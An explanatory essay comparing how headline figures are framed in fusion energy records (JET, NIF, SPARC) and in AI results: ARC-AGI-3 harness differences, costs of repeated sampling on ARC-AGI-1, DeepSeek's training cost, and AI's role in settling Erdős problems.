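JET's last records were announced as amounts of energy, which don't show how close a shot came to breakeven unless the heating energy is also given. In early 2022 EUROfusion, the consortium behind the experiments, announced 59 MJ of "sustained fusion energy", more than double JET's 21.7 MJ from 1997. EPFL's *JET Tokamak's Latest Fusion Energy Record* (2024) reported "a new world energy record of 69 megajoules". Wurzel and Hsu give the gains as 0.33 and 0.37, so the second shot needed about 186 MJ of heating to release its 69 MJ. NIF's December 2022 shot released less than a twentieth as much energy but had four times the gain.

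The gain of 0.37 was twice the 0.18 of the steady 1997 shot but well below the 0.62 of that year's brief record shot, and EUROfusion noted in its release that the 16 MW peak still stood. The steady shot is the fairer comparison because the researchers were testing long pulses of the sort ITER will need and were not trying for a high gain. Athina Kappatou, one of the leaders of the experiments, told World Nuclear News (*New world record set in JET's final fusion experiments*) that the record was "actually a by-product".

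EUROfusion's release gave the energy, the duration and the average power of about 11 MW, but not the gain. It quoted ITER's director general calling that power level "nearly industrial scale". That much heat would make about 4 MW of electricity, and the heating systems were putting about three times as much power into the plasma as fusion produced. Accounts of the second record were more explicit about the shortfall. The European Physical Society's *Nuclear fusion European joint experiment achieves energy record* states that the plasma took in more heating energy than fusion gave back, and that an energy gain is "physically impossible" in JET or any other existing magnetic machine because these machines are too small.

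### NIF's record and the private firms' "net fusion energy"

NIF's record shot in April 2025, with a gain of 4.13, repeated an improved target design that had produced 5 MJ and a gain of 2.4 earlier that year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the increase to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) gives 2.05 MJ of laser light and a gain of 4.2 for the record shot, while the laboratory's annual report gives 2.08 MJ. This small difference in gain also comes from the denominator, the laser energy, but it is harmless because everyone means the same quantity.

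Brunton, who directs NIF, told the facility's users in February 2026 that the 8.6 MJ record still stood. Debris had damaged the laser's optics, and staff had temporarily capped its energy at 1.9 MJ. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ should raise yields above 30 MJ, a gain of more than 11, but it depends on funding and won't operate until 2032.

Private companies are now preparing their own announcements. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts firm, is building a tokamak called SPARC, which in August 2026 it expected to start operating within months. Writing for the company, Shankland (2026) says in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that NIF is the only machine to have reached "net fusion energy", which he defines as a gain above 1, meaning more energy from fusion "than needed to sustain it". This is scientific gain, so the term applies to NIF even though it draws hundreds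 of megajoules from the grid to release 8.6.

CFS is open about its definition, putting "Q>1" in the article's title, and it designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so a gain of 1 isn't its final target. But Shankland's claim that passing 1 will prove the company has the core physics, engineering, manufacturing and operations for its planned power plants goes too far. A magnetic plant would need a gain of about 4 just to run itself, so a gain of 1 would be strong evidence about SPARC's plasma and magnets but much weaker evidence about the plant.

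Another firm, Helion, has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, which is easier to check because the customer will know whether it received power. But a plant could deliver electricity to a customer while drawing more than that from the grid, so delivery alone wouldn't show a net gain. TechSpot quotes Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He wants to keep the distinction between pilot and commercial plants "very clear in our mind", because he expects the early plants to need about ten years of testing and a commercial reactor to arrive around mid-century.

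## The software around the model: two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The NIF shot of December 2022 had a gain of 1.54 or about 0.01, depending on how much of the facility counted as part of the experiment. AI evaluators face a similar choice about how much software counts as part of the system they are testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra played the same puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses, and scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

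### The games and the scoring rule

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, a blue shape and an orange shape move as mirror images of each other. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked this out by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions. The previous version, Opus 4.7, never stated the rule and needed 136 actions.

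Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send through the AI companies' servers. ARC Prize reserves another 55 for a competition and guards them more tightly.

The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Reasoning is free, and only moves in the game count. If people need $h_\ell$ actions to finish level $\ell$ and the AI needs $a_\ell$, the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, gives the level a score of

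$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. (ARC Prize's own paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32.) Because of the square, an AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human number, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%.

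Later levels count for more. If the AI finishes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, the game score is

$$S_{game}=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right),$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all games. Take a game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21. An AI that earns the maximum on levels 2 to 6 but takes twice the human number of actions on level 1 still gets 100%, because the bonuses cover the loss. If it stumbles in the same way on level 6 instead, it gets 89%. If it never finishes level 6, it can't get more than 71%, however well it played the rest.

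### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize recruited members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, no training, and about 20 minutes, with a cutoff at 30. Roughly ten people tried each game. ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions, counting only the people who finished that level. When an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

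ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people, and usually five or more, finished each game. The foundation revised or dropped any game that failed this test, so the 100% reflects how it selected the games, not how often people solve them. In its published records for the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another.

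OpenAI estimated from these records that the average tester would score 48%. That is much lower than the median finisher's 100% because unfinished levels score zero and squaring lowers scores for slow play. Someone who matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gives up scores 29%. The estimate may understate human ability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many players gave up long before their time ran out, and a tester with more at stake might have persisted.

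A user of the forum LessWrong, momom2, described the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. The accusation of rigging is too strong, since the foundation published its rule for including games, but the objection to the headline is fair because the two percentages measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that somebody solved, while the AI figure is an efficiency score on which the average tester would also fall well short of 100%. Chollet replied to critics on the forum Hacker News that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas many benchmarks compare AI with people who hold doctorates. That is true of the testers as a whole, but the baseline on a hard late level comes only from the few who got that far.

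### What each harness keeps

A game can last hundreds of turns, and since a model has no memory between calls, the harness determines what it can see of its own past. In the setup that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, a turn works like this:

1. The harness sends the model a short set of instructions, the history so far and the current grid as text.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a visible reply that ends with an action. It can put notes in the reply.
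3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply and the new grid to the history. It discards the private reasoning.
4. When the history grows past 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for some levels, so a model can lose its record of how a level began before finishing it, unless it keeps copying its notes into new replies.

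The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features in the model developer's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. The model's private reasoning stays available from one turn to the next. When the history gets too long, the developer's software condenses it, a step called compaction.

| Information from earlier turns | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
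|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | discarded after every action | kept |
| Notes in visible replies | kept until they reach the size limit | kept, then condensed |
| Old grids and moves | deleted past the size limit | condensed |

By default, ARC Prize doesn't give models tools such as web search or a way to run code.

The Standard harness has changed. In March, ARC Prize told models in the instructions that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, and expected them to write notes as a result. GPT and Gemini models often replied with just an action, so they had only a list of past moves to refer to. On 1 June ARC Prize reworded the instructions to invite notes explicitly. It didn't re-test the six models it had already scored, because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the early GPT and Gemini scores may be too low.

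ARC Prize had already changed the scoring on 14 April, when it replaced the second-best human with the median human as the baseline and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15. It also published new versions of 15 games that day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparisons across that date mix differences in the AI's quality with changes to the games and the scoring rule. ARC Prize put the effect of the scoring change at about half a percentage point, which matters when the best model scores 0.5%, as it did at launch, but hardly matters when it scores 60%. The official scores below for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and later models date from after both changes.

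### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI found this odd for a model that had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers read the attempts and concluded that Sol had to work out each game again on every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in the official harness. With its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported no scores for the two settings separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

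OpenAI tested its own model on games that anyone can download, which would normally be a reason for caution. That matters less here because any advantage from having seen the games would also have helped in the first run. The result supports the claim that the two settings roughly tripled Sol's score on those games, but not a comparison between 38.3% and the official 7.8%, which came from different games. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but harder in its current testing policy. Sol's scores in the same kind of harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official ones, fit the paper's description.

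The Decoder's headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem. It compares Sol's 38.3% with the record of 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set, but Opus 5 had played the semi-private games in the official harness, while Sol had played the public games in OpenAI's. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at the "high" reasoning effort setting, not at the maximum.

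In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that every customer can use, as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue".

### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it in both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best Standard score was 62.7%, at maximum effort, and the best Provider Adapter score was 99.9%, at high effort. The Provider Adapter score at maximum effort was 98.6%.

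Astra's scores varied widely with reasoning effort in the Standard harness, from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, and even with reasoning turned off Astra beat its best Standard result by 34 points. With reasoning off in the Standard harness, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but one possibility is that a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

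With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The score doesn't reflect most of this advantage, because a level completed in 7% fewer actions than the baseline already earns the maximum. An AI slightly better than the median finisher and one that needs half the moves can therefore both score 100%.

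OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% and presented the release as the start of an AGI era. Many outlets compared that score with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had also compared them directly. The like-for-like scores are 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. That is still a very large gain in two months, but it is about eightfold, not the nearly thirteenfold that the popular comparison implied.

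TNW's headline errs in the opposite direction by overstating the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings, so the harness alone doesn't explain Astra's 99.9%. That score required both a better model and a harness that kept the model's reasoning.

In November, scores again depended on the software around the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted ARC Prize's Standard score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and gave 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's public table of scores, *Results*, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, which must also come from a non-Standard setup.

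| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, run by OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

So the ranking depends on the harness. Anthropic's model led by nearly nine points in the Standard harness, and OpenAI's led by about two in the other. The smaller lead means little, since ARC Prize runs each test once and GPT-6 Astra's scores varied by three points between effort settings. With the developers' features switched on, the leading models all score so close to 100% that the benchmark no longer separates them. The Standard harness still separates them, but it partly measures how well a model chooses what to write down before its reasoning disappears.

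### Arguments for each harness

ARC Prize originally held that official scores should involve no special harness, and it had evidence to support this. A team at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 that raised its score on a variant of one public game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. If official scores allowed software like this, they would partly measure how much work engineers had put into these particular games. The Decoder reported that, at launch, Chollet argued that ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence shouldn't need hand-crafted prompts either.

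This is a good reason to exclude the Duke harness but a weaker reason to exclude the Provider Adapter. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and neither feature involves knowledge of puzzle games. ARC Prize predicted in its March paper that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' products.

A uniform harness is also not necessarily neutral. Given identical instructions, some models wrote notes and others sent only actions. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to use the same procedure for people and machines, but the Standard harness made the model start each move without its earlier reasoning, while human testers kept theirs.

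With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the developer's servers preserve, so outsiders know less about what produced the score. Companies also offer different features, which makes it harder to attribute a gap between two scores to the models themselves. Real use also varies. OpenAI's settings match its own products, but the company was still urging outside developers to switch from its older API. A product built on that API without retained reasoning might perform more like the Standard result.

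ARC Prize tried a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. The model wrote a maze solver for one game and a program to predict patrols' movements. The foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. That joint performance may be what matters to a company deciding whether to deploy the system.

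In fusion, drawing the boundary more widely makes the result look worse, because each extra piece of equipment adds to the energy used. On ARC-AGI-3, the wider boundary raised Astra's best score by 37 points, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The extra software preserved work that the model would otherwise have had to repeat. Scientific gain leaves out energy losses that a power plant would have, whereas the Standard harness made the model lose work that OpenAI's own products preserve. The Standard score of 62.7% therefore understated what people could do with Astra, but it was still the better figure for comparing Astra with earlier models that ARC Prize had tested in the same way.

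Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report the two conditions separately and label each result, but its Results table puts both in a single ARC-AGI-3 column without naming the harness. That column lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the Standard harness, alongside GPT-6.2's 100%, from the Provider Adapter.

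## Compute, money and repeated attempts

GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 cost less to produce than its lower one. Usually the higher score costs more, because the developer has paid for longer reasoning or more attempts at each task.

### At least one success in n tries

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $n$ tries (the measure called pass@k) is

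$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. If its success rate per try is $p$ and it stops at the first success, it needs $1/p$ tries on average. If each try costs $c$ to run and $v$ to check, a solved task costs $(c+v)/p$ on average.

The formula holds for a single task but fails badly on a benchmark's average. Imagine a test where the model solves half the tasks with probability 0.5 per try and the other half with probability 0.001. One try per task gives an average score of 25%. Putting 25% into the formula predicts about 94% after ten tries, but the real average would be about 50%, because the model would solve nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern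 in small models working on 128 maths problems. Each problem followed the formula, but the average rose much more slowly, with $-\log(\text{average})\approx a\,n^{-b}$ for constants $a$ and $b$, because the models almost never solved a few of the problems.

Repeated attempts are useful only if something can identify a successful one, as automatic tests can for computer code. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on a benchmark of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250 tries each, when the best single-try system fixed 43%. On maths problems without a checker, a small Llama model produced the right answer at least once in 10,000 tries for 98.44% of the problems. Methods for choosing one of those answers got only 41.41% of the problems right, barely more than the 40.50% they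 got when choosing from 100 tries.

Several attempts with one model can cost less than a single attempt with another. In the same experiments, five attempts at each of 300 bugs with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.62% of them, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.70%. DeepSeek therefore cost about 12 cents per fixed bug, compared with 64 cents for Claude. But the benchmark came with tests for checking whether a fix is correct, and a programmer facing a new bug may have none.

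### Majority voting

Without a checker, developers can take the most common answer across many tries, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. In the standard example, given in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM model went from 56.5% on grade-school word problems with one try to 74.4% with a vote over 40. The correct answer can win with only 30% of the tries if the wrong answers are scattered, but if 40% of tries give the same wrong answer, adding more makes the vote more likely to pick it.

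Accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with the number of tries, although the textbook says it does. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting among the answers raised the average score slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Voting pushes a model towards being always right or always wrong on each question, so it removes the occasional right answers on questions the model usually gets wrong. The average still rose because a few very large gains outweighed the many losses.

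Stronger models may gain less from voting. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a model that reasons before answering makes fewer mistakes but more often repeats the same one, which a vote can't correct. The evidence that this reduces the benefit of voting is weak so far (p = 0.10). Researchers have also tried letting a smarter judge overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the answers such a judge corrects separately from those it makes wrong, since a net gain of two points could mean two corrections and no new errors, or twelve corrections and ten new errors.

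### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of static puzzles. Each has about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and draw a missing "after" grid exactly. Solvers get two answers per puzzle. The examples also provide a partial check, because a program can test a candidate rule on them and reject it if it fails. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used this check to raise a cheap open model's score from 15.5% to 67.25% on the public puzzles, at $0.62 per puzzle. In a simpler version of their harness, using the examples to choose among candidates scored about 95% as high as perfect selection would have.

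In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Chollet argued in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, though he could only speculate about how o3 turned its samples into an answer. The 6-sample result supports his argument better than the 1,024-sample one.

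OpenAI never sold the preview, so nobody outside the company knew what a run cost. ARC Prize estimated it by multiplying the number of tokens (the chunks of text that developers bill by) by the price of another OpenAI model. The large run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, a count that stayed the same while the price used in the estimate changed.

| Date of estimate | Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
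|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 (price of o1-pro) | about $600 | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 (price of o3-pro) | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

Sherwood News reported the estimate's jump from $3,400 to as much as $30,000. Some old estimates remain in use after being corrected. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) still gives about $3,000, and the row for the 6-sample run on the public puzzles in ARC Prize's own table still appears to use the March price.

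On the latest prices the small run cost $2,680 in all and the large one $456,000. The extra money bought 11.8 more puzzles, so each one cost

$$\frac{456{,}000-2{,}680}{87.5-75.7}\approx\$38{,}400.$$

The average solved puzzle in the small run cost about $35. At the March prices, each extra puzzle would have cost nearly $290,000. At either set of prices, an extra puzzle costs roughly 1,100 times as much as the average solved puzzle in the small run, so this ratio is more reliable than the dollar figures. One would expect such a ratio if o3 solved the remaining puzzles only once in hundreds of tries.

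Only the small run qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a limit of $10,000 per run. At the March prices, the small run would have cost about $20,000 and exceeded the limit too. ARC Prize no longer seems to enforce the limit. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but GPT-5.6 Sol has an official score for its maximum-effort run, which cost close to $20,000 according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

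OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. This wasn't cheating, since those puzzles are meant for training and the scored ones were different, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives several reasons for the lower scores: the released o3 was a different model, was tuned for chat, had less computing power for each answer, and hadn't trained directly on the puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller. Nobody can say how much each of these mattered. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard because those answers were mostly for the easier puzzles.

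The December scores accurately reflected what OpenAI could build, but they misled customers who took them as a description of the product that followed.

### What the same scores cost later

Sceptics who dismissed the result because of its price were proved wrong within about a year, as prices fell. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 per puzzle. In December GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64. *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) quotes an ARC Prize post that called this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% for $1.88 and Gemini 3 Flash 84.7% for $0.17. GPT-5.6 passed 90% that summer at a cost Alberto called negligible.

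The size of the fall in cost depends on the starting point. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, compared Gemini 3 Pro's $0.49 with $200 for the o3 preview at a similar score, a roughly 400-fold fall. ARC Prize repriced the o3 preview the next month, which reduced the fall to about 50-fold. The 390 figure also reflects this repricing. It would have been nearly 3,000 at the March prices.

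Vahdati and colleagues argue that the 390-fold fall in cost came mostly from running fewer samples in parallel, not from better reasoning. They have a point about the baseline, because the 1,024-sample run was a very wasteful way to gain 12 points. Compared with the 6-sample run, GPT-5.2 Pro only cut the cost by about half. But it also scored 15 points higher, which running fewer samples can't explain. Familiarity with the puzzles may explain part of the higher score. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour numbering though the prompt hadn't mentioned it, and concluded that models had been trained on ARC data, by accident or on purpose.

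Spending more still raises scores on harder tests. For ARC-AGI-2, the company Poetiq built a harness that had Gemini 3 Pro propose and revise its answers. The harness raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 per puzzle. That is roughly $130 for each extra puzzle solved, far below o3's $38,400. Such costs are rough. Another ARC-AGI-2 system cost $38.99 per puzzle in the official run and $19.69 in its developers' own run on the public puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) attributes the difference to failed calls to the model, which the system had to repeat; 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed even in the cheaper run.

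Gundlach and colleagues studied trends in benchmark scores and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On the graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. A chart of record scores therefore overstates what a customer with a fixed budget gained, while a chart at a fixed budget leaves out abilities that will be cheap a year later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that prices per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%, but could not establish any fall in the price per completed task.

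### What a human attempt costs

In 2024 ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues put the human cost at $0.30 to $0.60, the pay for one or two minutes of work at a median wage. They conclude that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable results, but their figure of $0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash is below their lower estimate for a person.

ARC Prize published two costs for human testers on ARC-AGI-3. The first was based on pay. Testers received $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games, which is $12.78 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. The second counted only the energy the brain uses. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that is about 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game. Before bonuses, the pay per game is about 19,000 times the energy cost.

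The human counterpart to the AI's cost is the fee paid to testers, because the AI's cost is a retail price that has to cover chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit as well as electricity. ARC Prize instead calls the brain's energy the closer proxy. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, some 27 times the fee. The gap narrows if only finished games count, because testers completed 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, a finished game cost about $35 in fees and bonuses, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The brain's energy would be the right figure to compare with the electricity the chips used, but ARC Prize's comparison doesn't include that. Vahdati and colleagues do compare energy, and estimate that AI uses a million to ten million times as much per puzzle as a person. That can't be true of the cheap models. A million times their human figure is about 670 kilowatt-hours,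 which would cost over $130 at ARC Prize's electricity price, but Gemini 3 Flash solved puzzles for 17 cents.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of training a model also depends on what is included. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. That is about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. The report stated that the total covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

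The number attracted wide attention only in late January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many news reports compared the $5.6 million with the billions American companies were spending on data centres, and some gave it as the cost of R1. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

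SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, soon estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus more than $900 million to run them. Neither this estimate nor the $5.6 million figure is the cost of V3. The $5.6 million covers a single training run, while the estimate covers the servers that made DeepSeek able to attempt that run, which it also used for research, other models and serving customers.

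The fairest comparison is with another developer's training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On his figure, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than one from many months earlier, not hundreds of times cheaper, which he considered roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. The $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run with DeepSeek's methods already in hand. A newcomer trying to catch up would have had to spend much more than that before starting the final run.

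## Human help and earlier work: what "solved by AI" covers in mathematics

Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, announcements that AI has solved a mathematical problem can leave out the earlier work that made the success possible. Someone chooses the problem, and earlier papers supply methods and sometimes the answer itself. People may guide the model as it works, and someone pays for the computing. A person or a program checks the argument, and somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it. Headlines name the problem and the company or model. They most often omit the earlier papers and the problems the system failed to solve, and they sometimes omit the mathematician who steered the work.

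In an early and widely publicised case, problems presented as open already had answers. A problem that is still open should be a cleaner test than a benchmark such as FrontierMath, because no model can have trained on an answer that doesn't exist.

### Ten Erdős problems and Tao's tally

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, some of them curiosities and some deep. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and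 partial solutions to 11.

Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted their mistake. Unlike the numbers in most of the fusion announcements, Weil's was false, since all ten problems had already been solved. The search was still useful, because Bloom follows these problems closely and had missed all ten solutions.

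Careful people made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price posted a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price kept going, and in January GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

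Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In February 2026, according to Howlett, the page listed about 100 problems that AI tools had helped move into the "solved" column since October. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases a model had combined known theorems into a new or better solution, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. So "AI has helped settle 100 Erdős problems" and "AI has solved two Erdős problems on its own" were both defensible summaries of the page.

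Those counts are ten months old, and the mix has certainly shifted towards original proofs since then. Howlett wrote that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems, but that was out of date by May. Bloom's site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August, but the solved count includes all the problems people solved without AI, so it can't replace the tally.

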